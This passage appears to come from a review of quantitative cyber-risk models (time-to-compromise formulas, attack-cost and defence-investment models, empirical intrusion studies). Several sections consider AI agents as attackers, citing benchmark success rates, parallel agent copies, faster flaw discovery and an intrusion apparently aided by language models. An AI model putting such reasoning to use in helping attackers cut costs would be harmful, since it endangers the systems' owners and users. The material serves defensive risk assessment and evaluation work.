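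To turn times into risk, McQueen and colleagues assumed that the probability of a successful attack is inversely proportional to the time it takes. If break-in times are exponentially distributed, this is nearly true when the attacker has much less time than the average break-in takes, but not when the attacker has more. For the expert attacking the single machine, cutting the number of flaws from 19 to 11 reduces risk by 23% under the inverse rule. Under the exponential distribution, if the expert has five days, the chance of success falls from 82% to 73%, only an 11% reduction. The benefit of a defence therefore depends on how long the attacker is prepared to continue.

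Using the shortest route also means assuming that the attacker knows the whole network after the first day and never takes a wrong turn. Leversage and Byres (2008), in *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise*, instead estimated how attackers move through the network. They divided it into zones and modelled the states an attacker can be in within each zone. They borrowed their model of how the attacker chooses a strategy from biologists, who use it to predict the behaviour of predators. They represented the strategies as Markov chains, in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current state.

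A Markov chain can include setbacks. Suppose an attacker needs two days to enter an outer zone and three days for each attempt on an inner one. If 40% of attempts fail and send the attacker back to the start, the expected total time *E* satisfies *E* = 2 + 3 + 0.4*E*, so *E* is about 8.3 days, compared with five days from a shortest-route calculation.

Leversage and Byres combined these chains with a modified version of the McQueen formula. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt report in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities* that Leversage and Byres used the average number of flaws per machine in a zone, rather than a separate count for each machine, and accounted for how often the defender reviews network access rules. The method produces intervals for the mean time-to-compromise, which managers can calculate quickly and use to compare ways of spending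 a security budget. Averaging over a zone makes the method easier to apply to large networks, but it could hide one badly maintained machine, like the one that determined the result in the Idaho study.

### Faults in the formula and their repair

Zieger, Freiling and Kossakowski (2018), in *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation*, found several mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the McQueen model. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt say the mathematical fault is in the expected number of tries.

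The problem is probably that the formula counts in whole numbers, while the number of usable flaws is usually a fraction. The error is easiest to see for a novice facing a single flaw, where *a* = 0.15. The attacker has to make exactly one try, but the published sum, stopped at the last whole number, gives 0.15 tries, and the simplified formula gives 1.74. This changes the table above by less than two days, because a novice with so few flaws to choose from spends most of the time waiting for new ones.

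The formula also treats chance inconsistently. It calculates *N* as if a fixed share of the machine's flaws were usable, and *u* as if each flaw had an independent chance of being usable. For a novice and 11 flaws, the first assumption gives 1.65 usable flaws every time, while the second gives a 17% chance that none are usable. One repair is to treat the flaws as independent in both calculations. The expected number of tries, given that one succeeds, is then 1/*f* − *vu*/(1 − *u*). This gives one try for a single flaw and about 4.5 for a novice facing 11.

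Zieger and colleagues rebuilt every part of the metric with continuous quantities and called the new version β-TTC. It models attackers' skill with a beta distribution rather than sorting them into four classes. The beta distribution is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that can describe, for example, a population with many weak attackers and a few very strong ones. β-TTC also uses published ratings of each flaw's characteristics, so a flaw that is hard to exploit counts differently from an easy one. According to Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt, it gives separate times for attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and for attacks that run the attacker's own code. Zieger and colleagues found its predictions more realistic than the original's when they applied both to a national response team's database of flaws.

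The third process also has the wrong waiting time, because half an interval should not be subtracted. McQueen and colleagues assume that new flaws appear at random at a constant rate, so the average wait from any starting point is a full interval. Subtracting half would be correct if flaws appeared at regular intervals. Using the full interval raises the time an expert needs against a machine with no known flaws from 21 days to 36.

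Alshawish and de Meer (2019), in *Risk mitigation in electric power systems*, objected to reporting a single average because it hides how uncertain the estimate is. They gave each duration a probability distribution and sampled from these repeatedly to get a distribution of break-in times. They also replaced the approximation for *P*₁ with an exact formula, but this hardly matters for an expert facing 19 flaws, since both versions give about 60% with the original constants. The spread of break-in times matters more, especially if the attackers differ in skill. If a machine with 11 flaws is equally likely to face a novice or an expert, the average time is about 27 days, but an expert would need about four.

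Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt's own version shows how much the results depend on the constants. They replaced the 5.8 days for writing an exploit with 6 to 37 days, depending on skill. They took the figures on flaws from a database for industrial systems, and the number of available exploits from Metasploit's general collection. For a screen that staff use to control machinery, they estimated that an expert would need five days to break in and a novice 3,594 days, almost ten years. The novice would spend most of that time waiting for new flaws, which appeared on average every 322 days for that type of equipment and attack.

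### Entering an AI agent as the attacker

None of these models was designed for an AI agent. The original model ties several abilities to one skill level, so an expert has more exploits than a novice and can also use a larger share of the flaws. An agent may know many published exploits but be poor at writing new ones, or the reverse, so testers would have to measure *m*, *f* and the durations separately instead of assigning it a single skill level.

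A benchmark score cannot be used directly as *f*. Claude Mythos Preview's 17% success rate on ExploitGym would make it barely better than McQueen's novice, but the benchmark's cases are probably much harder than the 20 flaws the Idaho expert judged. Testers would need to draw the flaws from the kind of system whose defence they want to grade. Human solution times are also an unreliable basis for inferring an agent's skill class. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that the times recorded in hacking competitions partly reflect when teams chose to start a puzzle, how many points it was worth and how long their programs took to run.

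The one-day minimum for an attacker with a working exploit also looks too long. *Five AI attacks the same three blind spots*, a blog post by the security company Vectra AI, describes an intrusion in November 2025 in which the attacker gained administrator privileges in under ten minutes, apparently with help from language models. The attacker used login credentials left exposed online, a route the McQueen model doesn't cover, so the case doesn't supply a new value for *t*₁. But it suggests that some kinds of break-in can now take less than a working day.

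The formula also mixes working days with calendar days. The first process uses an eight-hour working day, while the 5.8 and 30.42 days come from calendar dates. For a human attacker, the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but an agent can work around the clock and fit eight hours of work into a third of a calendar day.

#### The supply of exploits

McQueen and colleagues assume that an attacker either has an exploit or lacks one. Their figure of 5.8 days for adding a new exploit measures how quickly exploit code appeared in public, not how long one attacker needed to write it. For an agent that writes exploits on demand, it is more useful to measure the share of flaws it can exploit and how much time and computing each exploit takes.

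Making exploits easier to develop might also change which flaws matter. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, by Allodi, Massacci and Williams, models attackers who delay because developing an exploit takes a lot of initial work. It predicts that those who attack large numbers of targets will exploit only one flaw per version of a program, prefer simple flaws and be slow to take up new ones. If agents sharply reduced that initial work, more flaws would be worth exploiting, and the assumption that exploits are spread evenly over flaws might become more accurate than it was in 2005.

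#### Parallel attempts

The model has one attacker who tries one flaw at a time, but an agent's operator can run many copies at once. Suppose 11 copies of an agent with a novice's abilities each work on a different flaw of the same machine. The second process then takes 5.8 days instead of 26, and the expected time-to-compromise falls from 51 days to 35. It falls no further because the copies still have a 17% chance of finding nothing they can use. Running more copies of an agent with an expert's abilities doesn't shorten the second process, because the first try always succeeds.

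The 11 copies finish sooner but do more work. Their tries take about 64 agent-days in total, compared with an average of 26 for a single agent that stops at its first success. Olovsson and colleagues' distinction between effort and elapsed time therefore matters more for agents than it did for students. A tester should state both, because the attacker pays for the total work, while the elapsed time limits how long a defender has to respond.

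If break-in times were exponential throughout, ten separate one-hour attempts would have the same chance of success as one ten-hour attempt. But an agent that remembers nothing between attempts might repeat the learning phase ten times and never reach the standard phase. Testers could check this by giving the same agent the same total time, either split into short attempts or as one long attempt. If the results differ, the attacker budget needs to specify both the number of attempts and the length of each.

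#### How quickly new flaws appear

The 30.42-day interval is the assumption that an AI agent could change most. It makes the third process so slow that an expert facing even one known flaw never needs it, and explains why repairing the last flaw helps so much. Alshawish and de Meer added a separate term for finding a new "zero-day", a flaw not yet publicly known, and set its average at 65 days based on the observed lifetimes of such flaws. Like the 30.42-day interval, this figure reflects a time when people did the searching.

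For example, a hypothetical agent has an expert's stock of exploits and can exploit every known flaw, but it needs only 0.1 days to use an existing exploit and 0.5 days to write a new one.

| Attacker | 11 known flaws | No known flaws | Time gained by repairing all 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 3.8 days | 21.0 days | 17 days |
| Agent that must wait for new flaws | 0.3 days | 15.7 days | 15 days |
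| Agent that finds a new flaw in two days | 0.3 days | 2.5 days | 2 days |

Repairing flaws keeps most of its benefit against an agent that only writes exploits faster, because the agent still has to wait for somebody to discover a flaw. An agent that discovers flaws faster removes nearly all of that benefit. On a scale that counts only repaired flaws, its curve would be almost flat for any budget of a week or more, and the defender would need other kinds of protection to slow it down.

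The formula itself would also need to change for such an agent. It counts the third process only when the first two fail, which is reasonable if discovery takes months, but not if it takes about as long as exploiting a known flaw. The agent could then pursue both at once and use whichever succeeded first. The expected time would be the average of the shorter time in each attack, which is never more than the lower of the two separate averages.

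## Models of what an attack costs and what defence buys

The time it takes to break in doesn't show whether an attack is worth making. Ten days of an expert's work may cost more than the attacker could steal, while ten days of computing may cost very little. Models that count money or effort can directly compare an attack's cost with its likely reward, and some also include the defender's spending.

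### From work factor to a market price

The work factor of a protection is the effort an attacker must spend to defeat it. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder took the idea from analysts of physical security, who compared the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. One of their examples was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Trying them all takes up to 26 days for an attacker who types one every five seconds, but less than half a second for a computer that tries a million per second. The work factor therefore depends on the attacker's equipment as well as the protection.

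Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the idea applied only imperfectly to computers. Attackers often can't defeat a protection by trying every possibility, so they search for a mistake in the software or wait for the hardware to fail. It is very hard to estimate how long either will take.

In 2000 Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood revived the idea as "adversary work factor". A Bellevue University page on security management quotes their hypothesis that it can be measured and can reveal the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex systems, and compares it to the burglary ratings of safes. But software, unlike safes, has no standard list of tools or test attack, which may be why Bodeau and Graubart later found red-team work factor too vague for good comparisons.

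*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes using a market to measure the effort needed to break a system. It defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company can establish an upper bound on the cost to break a rival's system by offering a reward for a working exploit. If someone sells the company an exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the system's cost to break is at most $5,000.

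A company can put a lower limit on the cost of breaking its product by offering a reward for every new flaw and repairing each one until the reports stop. If nobody claims a reward of $20,000, breaking the product presumably costs at least that much. Schechter suggested starting with a low reward and raising it gradually, so that the company doesn't overpay. A tester who withholds a flaw to get a higher reward risks someone else reporting it first.

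The lower limit is less reliable than the upper one. It assumes that everyone who could find a flaw knows about the reward and would rather sell to the company than to a criminal. It can also go out of date. If a new AI agent makes searching for flaws much cheaper, a reward that nobody claimed last year is no longer evidence of security.

### When an attack pays

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt succeeds, *V* the value of success to the attacker, and *c* the cost of the attempt. An attack is profitable on average when

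*p* × *V* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *p* gives *V* > *c*/*p*. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* of them on average and pays *c* for each, so *c*/*p* is the average cost per success. It is also the prize value above which the attack is worthwhile.

In 2025, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security company Wiz and Irregular, applied this measure to AI agents. The agents solved three of the ten puzzles in 30–60% of runs at about $2 a run, or roughly $3 to $7 per success. These figures exclude the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying any people involved. If an attacker spends $10,000 on such preparations and succeeds 100 times, that adds $100 to the cost of each success. The agents failed every run on one puzzle, so its cost per success can't be calculated.

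A small, cheap model with a low success rate can be better value for an attacker than a large, expensive one that usually succeeds.

| Defence | Small model: cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success | Large model: cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $2 | 10% | $20 | $40 | 80% | $50 |
| One added control | $3 | 2% | $150 | $50 | 50% | $100 |
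| Two added controls | $4 | 0.1% | $4,000 | $80 | 20% | $400 |

Against weak defences, $1,000 buys an average of 50 break-ins with the small model and 20 with the large one. A benchmark that reported only success rates would not show this, because the large model's success rate is far higher at every level of defence.

The first added control raises the cost of each attempt, because agents use more tokens before they succeed or give up, and lowers the share of attempts that succeed. The small model's cost per success rises 7.5-fold (1.5 times the cost per attempt and a fifth of the success rate), while the large model's doubles. If a break-in is worth $120, the control makes attacks with the small model unprofitable, but not attacks with the large one.

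Cost per success doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to get into a particular target. Suppose a weakly defended network locks the attacker out after three attempts. The small model gets in only 27% of the time and the large one 99%. The small model's cost per success is still $20, because the lockout reduces spending and successes in the same proportion. A low chance of entering any one network hardly matters to a criminal with thousands of possible victims, but it matters a great deal to a spy who needs to enter a specific one.

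#### Reusing an exploit

The same exploit may also work on many victims. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, therefore argued that an organisation isn't safe just because breaking into its software would cost more than the organisation has to steal. For a thief who robs one victim after another, they calculated the value of an exploit as

*E* = (*s* × *ℓ* − *q* × *F*) / *D*

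where *s* is the probability that a theft succeeds, *ℓ* is the value of the loot, *q* is the probability of conviction and *F* is the punishment expressed in dollars. *D* is the probability that using the exploit reveals it to defenders, who then repair the flaw. The top line is the average profit from one theft. The thief can use the exploit 1/*D* times on average before losing it.

Suppose the loot is $10,000, half of attempted thefts succeed, 1% lead to a punishment equivalent to $100,000, and 10% reveal the exploit. Each attempt earns an average of $4,000, and the exploit lasts ten attempts on average, so it is worth $40,000. If it costs $30,000 to develop, the thief makes a profit even though no victim holds more than $10,000. Doubling the chance that an attempt reveals the exploit halves its value to $20,000, and the thief would no longer develop it. Halving the success rate instead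 reduces the value to $15,000, because the risk of punishment stays the same.

Schechter and Smith also considered thieves who attack many victims at once, before anyone can issue a repair. They assumed that each extra target adds to the risk of losing all the loot. If every target holds the same amount and adds one percentage point of risk, attacking *n* targets yields, on average, *n* × (1 − 0.01*n*) times what one target holds. This average is highest at 50 targets, where it is 25 times what one target holds. If each target adds only half a point, the best number is 100 and the average yield doubles.

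In 2003, automating an attack on many victims meant using the same method on each one and searching for loot without human guidance. An AI agent could adapt to each network and judge what is worth stealing, so attackers would give up less loot by automating. Many simultaneous break-ins would still be hard to hide.

### When the attacker should give up

The decision rule above assumes that an attacker commits to the full cost of an attempt at the start, but an attacker can stop partway through. Carin, Cybenko and Hughes (2008), in *Cybersecurity Strategies*, calculated the best time to stop to illustrate QuERIES, their method for measuring the risk to protected software and deciding how much to spend on protecting it. They designed QuERIES for the US Department of Defense to assess protections against reverse engineering, in which someone extracts a program's secrets by studying a finished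 copy.

QuERIES represents the attack as a series of states that record which protections the attacker has defeated. Each action costs time and has some probability of moving the attacker to another state. The attacker can't observe the state directly and has to infer it from the program's behaviour. (Mathematicians call this a partially observable Markov decision process.)

A single red-team exercise would give only one break-in time, so Carin and colleagues estimate the probabilities with a betting market. One team of experts inspects the protected software and bets on the probabilities. A different team then attacks the software, and the outcome determines which bets pay out. Simulated attacks based on the market's estimates produce a distribution of break-in times.

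In one example, the secret is worth $30,000 and the attacker's time costs $60 an hour. As a rough rule, another hour is worth paying for only while its chance of success, given the failure so far, is above 60/30,000, or 0.2%. Carin and colleagues calculated that the attacker should give up after about 151 hours. The chance of success by then is about 25% and the expected cost is $7,895, so the attacker roughly breaks even. If the calculation ignored what the failure so far implies about the remaining chances, the attacker would continue for 1,300 hours.

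The attacker has a best time to stop only because the hourly chance of success falls as the attack goes on. If break-in times followed the exponential distribution that Jonsson and Olovsson found in their standard attack phase, that chance would stay constant, and the attacker should either not start or continue until the break-in succeeds. With the same prize and hourly cost, the attack would be worth starting if the average break-in time was under 500 hours. Testers who set a time limit for an AI agent could check whether its hourly success rate is still steady when the limit expires. If it is, a real attacker would have good reason to continue, and the test has probably stopped too early.

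#### The value of a fourth protection

Carin and colleagues then compared three protections with four, assuming the attacker already knew the best plan of attack. This knowledge alone cut break-in times by a factor of about 100.

| | Three protections | Four protections |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gives up after | 14.5 hours | 11 hours |
| Probability of success | 100% | 35% |
| Expected cost of the attack | $326 | $579 |
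| Expected gain after costs | $29,674 | $9,921 |

The fourth protection reduces the attacker's expected gain by $19,753 (the paper prints $19,953, apparently a subtraction error). The cost per success rises about fivefold, from $326 to about $1,650, mostly because the success rate is lower.

The 35% figure depends partly on how much computing power Carin and colleagues gave the simulated attacker. They used the same limit for planning against three protections and against four, and it wasn't enough to plan reliably against four. An attacker who could plan better might succeed more often, so it would be unsafe to apply the result to an AI agent with far more computing power.

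Ordinary red-team tests have a similar limit. According to the TIM Review, a technology management journal, Cybenko argued in a 2014 lecture that a red-team test shows only how well a system resists the amount of effort that was paid for. Real attackers may spend more, or pay lower wages and get more work for the same money.

### What defence spending buys

Economists have approached the subject from the defender's side. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes their model using *v* for the present probability of a breach, *L* for the loss a breach would cause and *z* for the extra money spent on security. The function *S*(*z*, *v*) gives the probability of a breach after that spending. For a fixed *v*, *S* is a success curve with defender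 effort in dollars on the horizontal axis.

Gordon and Loeb assumed that a company with no vulnerability stays that way, and that the probability remains *v* if the company spends nothing. They also assumed diminishing returns, so that every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before, and the probability approaches zero without reaching it. They examined two families of functions that meet these conditions:

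*S*₁ = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

*S*₂ = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

The constants *α* (above 0) and *β* (at least 1) describe how much protection the money buys.

In the first family, if a company starts with a 60% chance of a breach, *β* is 1, and *αz* grows by 1 for every $100,000 spent, the probability falls to 30% after the first $100,000. It falls to 20% after $200,000, 15% after $300,000, 10% after $500,000 and 5% after $1.1 million. Going from 10% to 5% therefore costs $600,000, more than the $500,000 it costs to go from 60% to 10%.

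Under these assumptions, a company should spend until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected loss. If a breach would cost $1.5 million, the company in the example should spend $200,000, which reduces its expected loss from $900,000 to $300,000. Spending another $100,000 would save only $75,000.

For both families, Gordon and Loeb showed that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without extra spending. In the example it is 22%. The 37% limit doesn't hold for every function that satisfies the general assumptions. Later researchers found some for which the best amount is up to half of the expected loss.

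Gordon and Loeb also concluded that a company shouldn't necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information. This result depends on the second family of functions. With the same *α* and an initial 99% chance of a breach, spending $500,000 reduces the chance to 94% under the second function and about 17% under the first. If a breach would cost $1.5 million, a company using the second function should spend nothing on information with a 99% chance of a breach, but about $300,000 if the chance is 60%. Using the first function, it should spend about $285,000 in the 99% case.

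Choosing between the families of models would require data on real attacks. *Quantitative Cyber-Security*, a set of lecture slides from Colorado State University's Cybersecurity Center, notes that Gordon and Loeb derived their model from economic concepts without using data.

Measured success curves could also test the assumption of diminishing returns. In the hypothetical example of two agents that both scored 50%, Agent A's success rate fell by only 5 percentage points at the first step up in defence but by 45 at each of the next two. If each level cost the same, this curve would fit neither family. Such curves are plausible when an attacker can easily get around one control but not several. A company that expected diminishing returns might then buy the first control, see little improvement and stop too soon.

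The model has no separate term for the attacker's budget, and it can represent a more capable attacker only with a higher *v* or a lower *α*. If a new AI agent halved *α* in the example, spending $200,000 would leave a 30% chance of a breach instead of 20%. An estimate of *α* from past breaches could therefore be wrong for new attackers even if it was accurate at the time.

### When both sides spend more

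In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that in some kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later. These conflicts include cyberattacks that use software flaws.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender search for them independently. Each unit of search has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one that the defender missed. If *q* is the probability that one side finds a given flaw, the attacker can use that flaw with probability *q*(1 − *q*). The probability of a successful attack is

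1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))^10

| Units of search by each side | 1 | 5 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the attack succeeds | 61% | 94% | 68% | 14% |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. The attacker's chances are highest when each side finds about half of the flaws. Beyond that point, the defender has usually repaired whatever the attacker finds.

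The later advantage for defenders depends on several conditions:

- **Both sides' searching has to grow.** If the defender stays at five units while the attacker goes from five to 40, the attack becomes almost certain to succeed.
- **Repairs have to reach users.** If users install only 90% of repairs, the probability of success never falls below 65% once both sides are searching heavily, because the attacker will probably find one of the flaws left open.
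- **The supply of flaws has to run out.** Developers who keep adding new code also add new flaws, which can keep the program near the stage that favours attack.

Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested that their argument could help predict the effects of AI systems that mainly increase the amount of work each side can do. But the model doesn't show which stage a real program has reached. A single success curve doesn't either, because it varies the defence while holding the attacker's budget fixed. Testers would need curves at several budgets to find out whether success rises or falls when *d* and *b* grow together.

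### Where AI lowers the cost of an attack

Dafoe also co-wrote Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* with Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025). They argued that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to need a lot of time, money or skill. Defenders can't use a high score on a puzzle to decide which protections to buy, so the paper proposed measuring how much a model reduces the cost of each stage of an attack.

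Rodriguez and colleagues compared measuring the cost of cyberattacks to measuring inflation. Statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, and evaluators could similarly track the cost of a basket of typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven types of attack, including phishing and the use of previously unknown flaws.

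To find out which stages of an attack cost most, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the work needed to repeat 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The experts assumed that a colleague of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted days of work into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year.

| Stage | Average share of an attack's cost |
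|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the means of attack) | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 19% |
| Actions on objectives, such as stealing data | 18% |
| Exploitation | 10% |
| Delivery | 8% |
| Command and control | 6% |
| Installation | 3% |

These shares limit how much AI can save by improving one stage. If weaponisation became free and nothing else changed, an average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If reconnaissance also became free, the attack would cost 45% as much as before. A tenfold reduction in cost would require large savings in almost every stage.

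The averages hide large differences between attacks. Where the final stage was a major expense, it cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies reached many organisations through a software supplier. A basket that weighted attacks by total cost could therefore mostly reflect a single attack.

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, which Google released in December 2024, on 50 unpublished puzzles from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. The model could run up to 30 commands per puzzle. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium puzzles and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rates were 40% for avoiding detection and attribution, 30% for developing malicious software, 11% for gathering information and about 6% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give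 attackers breakthrough capabilities. Models have since improved so much that the scores are mainly of historical interest.

The framework calls for a "cost differential score", but Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and no numerical score. To turn a success rate into a saving, they would also have needed the cost of each AI attempt and the cost of having a person do the same task. Suppose an attacker first tries an AI model, which costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and pays a person *H* to do the task if the model fails. The expected cost is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, so using the model saves money when *pH* is greater than *c*. At a success rate of 30%, the saving can't exceed 30% of the person's cost. Even under the generous assumption that the model's 30% success rate on malicious software applied to all of weaponisation, the average attack would be only about 11% cheaper.

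The cost of an attack is useful to defenders because it accounts for both the effort of each attempt and the chance of failure, and they can compare it with what a criminal would gain. They can also use it to decide which stage to make harder. For example, if AI makes reconnaissance almost free, hiding information about a network may delay attackers less than it used to, and defenders might do better to spend their money on a stage for which attackers still need skilled people.

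But cost alone isn't enough. Schechter and Smith model thieves who want a profit, and explicitly exclude attackers such as terrorists. A government that badly wants one secret may not care whether the attack costs $10,000 or $100,000. Its target needs to know the probability of a break-in at the largest budget the government is likely to use.

An average cost can also hide a change in who can attack. If an amateur can't complete one essential stage of an attack at any price, an AI agent that completes it makes the whole attack possible for them, though it might save an expert only a few hours. Rodriguez and colleagues' estimates assume a Google security expert of median skill, so they would reflect the hours saved but not the amateur's new ability to attack.

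The computing cost per success also depends on the price of tokens. If that price halved, the cost would halve too, even with the same agent and defence. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the success rate for a stated number of tokens at each defence level, so that readers can work out the cost at current prices.

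## How far the models match recorded attacks

The models of break-in time and attack cost rely on small experiments, expert guesses and assumptions borrowed from other fields. Researchers have since compared some of these models with records of real or staged attacks. The records support several general ideas, such as the value of quick patching, but give much less support to the exact formulas.

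### Known flaws as a predictor of break-in time

Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, tested whether a system's known flaws predict how quickly attackers get in. Their data came from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They used network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers to time 34 successful attacks, then compared the times with 18 metrics. All 18 metrics used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that scores the severity of individual flaws, but combined a system's scores in different ways. Some used only the most severe flaw, on the principle that an attacker needs just one way in.

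Metrics that used more of the scores correlated better with time-to-compromise, so Holm and colleagues considered the "weakest link" metrics less promising. However, they concluded that CVSS data alone does not accurately predict how long an attack takes.

The first result is consistent with the McQueen model, in which every extra flaw raises the chance that the attacker already has a suitable exploit. The second result is a reason for caution about any model whose main input is a list of flaws, even one like β-TTC that weights them by published ratings.

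With only 34 attacks, small differences between metrics mean little. In a sample of this size, a metric unrelated to break-in time has a 5% chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.34, positive or negative. If 18 such metrics were independent, the chance of at least one correlation that strong would be 60%. The real metrics share the same data, so the chance is probably lower, but the best metric's lead may still be partly due to luck.

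Timing only successful attacks can also hide differences between systems. Suppose attackers need an average of five hours to break into one system and ten to break into another, and an exercise lasts eight hours. If the times are exponentially distributed, the attacks that succeed before the exercise ends take an average of 3.0 hours against the first system and 3.5 against the second. The success rates differ more, at 80% and 55%, but they can't be calculated from a list that omits failed attacks.

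Lists of flaws may also predict so poorly because attackers prefer some flaws to others. *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity* (2018) uses records of two million attacks that Symantec's products detected on a million systems between 2009 and 2012. The attacks exploited 408 vulnerabilities, about a third of the 1,277 that Symantec's public data linked to malware or remote attacks. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, cite an estimate that only about 5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited. If the flaws on a machine were typical, a list of 19 would contain about one that attackers ever exploit. McQueen and colleagues were therefore right to doubt their own assumption that exploits are spread evenly over flaws.

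### Intrusions on 260,000 computers

In *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), Holm tested the common assumption that intrusions follow a Poisson process, in which they arrive at random at a constant average rate and the times between them are exponentially distributed. He used records of intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years.

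Other distributions fitted significantly better. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, was better for the time between intrusions and the number of intrusions. A Pareto distribution was better for the time to a computer's first intrusion. Both can have a heavy tail, so very long times are much more common than an exponential distribution would predict.

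Differences between computers are a likely reason. Suppose half of them suffer an intrusion every 100 days on average and the other half every 1,000 days, each at a constant rate. At first, a randomly chosen computer has about a 0.55% chance of an intrusion each day. Among computers that have lasted 300 days without one, only 6% are from the more vulnerable half, and the daily chance is about 0.16%. The risk seems to fall with time even though no computer has become safer. If the rates instead vary continuously across computers, following a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive quantities), the times to the first intrusion exactly follow a form of the Pareto distribution.

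Holm also found that the time to compromise tended to decrease with each successive intrusion on a computer. Perhaps the first intruder left a way back in, or the owner never repaired the original weakness. Differences between computers could also produce some of this pattern. In the example, about ten in eleven of the computers compromised on the first day are of the vulnerable kind, so the average time to their next intrusion is about 182 days, compared with 550 days for a computer chosen at random.

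Holm's records show that it is unsafe to assume a constant rate of intrusion for a large, mixed group of computers. They don't refute Jonsson and Olovsson's finding that break-in times were roughly exponential in the standard attack phase. Jonsson and Olovsson timed people who were actively attacking a system, while Holm's times include periods when nobody was trying. Holm's records also omit undetected intrusions.

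#### What a heavy tail does to the average

In the simplest Pareto distribution, the probability that a break-in takes longer than *t* is

(*m*/*t*)^*α*

where *m* is the shortest possible time and *α* describes how quickly the tail shrinks. The mean is *αm*/(*α* − 1) if *α* is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table gives hypothetical examples with a minimum of one day.

| *α* | Median time | Success within 5 days | Mean time |
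|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 days | 96% | 2 days |
| 1.2 | 1.8 days | 86% | 6 days |
| 1.05 | 1.9 days | 82% | 21 days |
| 0.9 | 2.2 days | 77% | Infinite |

The mean varies greatly from row to row, but the chance of success within five days varies fairly little. A few extremely long attacks determine the mean, and a defender cannot count on facing one of them.

The McQueen model gives an expert a mean of 21 days against a machine with no known flaws. Under an exponential distribution, this corresponds to a 21% chance of success within five days. Under the Pareto distribution in the third row, the same mean corresponds to an 82% chance. A mean time-to-compromise therefore says little about the risk over a fixed period unless the shape of the distribution is also known. (A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean, but if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 2, the mean is still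 more than seven times the median.)

The shape of the distribution also affects when an attacker should give up. In Carin and colleagues' example, the attacker should continue while the hourly chance of success is above 0.2%. Under a Pareto distribution with *α* = 1, that chance is 1/*t* after *t* hours without success, so the attacker should stop after about 500 hours. If the attacker doesn't know how strong the target is, each failed hour is evidence that it is strong.

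### Why well-defended firms can seem less safe

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending more on security always lowers the probability of a breach. In *SoK*, a 2021 review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme describe results in which more security spending, or even applying software updates, was associated with higher rates of compromise. They consider these results spurious because simple comparisons between firms ignore how much threat each firm faces and how exposed it is.

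A hypothetical group of 200 firms shows how this happens.

| | Well defended | Incident rate | Poorly defended | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, exposed firms | 80 firms | 50% | 20 firms | 70% |
| Small, obscure firms | 20 firms | 10% | 80 firms | 20% |
| All firms | 100 firms | 42% | 100 firms | 30% |

Good defence lowers the incident rate among both large and small firms. But well-defended firms have more incidents overall, because most of them are large and attract more attacks. Firms also buy protection after a breach, so a survey may record the purchase without showing that the breach came first. Better monitoring also raises the number of recorded incidents, since a firm that looks for intrusions will find more of them.

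Exposure can also hide a control's benefit when attackers make many attempts. Suppose a control halves the success rate of each independent attempt from 10% to 5%. For a firm that faces five attempts a year, the chance of at least one break-in falls from 41% to 23%. For a firm that faces 50, it falls only from 99.5% to 92%. Recording only whether the second firm suffered a break-in would barely show the improvement, although its average number of successful attacks has halved.

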